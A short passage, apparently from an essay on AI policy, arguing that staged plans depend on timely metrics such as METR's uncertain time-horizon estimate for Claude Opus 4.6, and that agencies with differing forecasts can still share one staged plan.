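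A staged plan depends on a metric that people can measure in time to act on it. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that a rule releasing money at 10 hours would have released it based on the central estimate, but not based on the lower end of the interval. The agency could use several metrics or act before the central estimate reaches the threshold, but it would then sometimes act too soon.

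Agencies that disagree about the future can still adopt the same plan. With these values, an agency that puts the chance of a break at 30% and one that puts it at 80% would both build in stages. They could cooperate without settling their disagreement, and an outsider couldn't tell from their plans alone that they disagreed.
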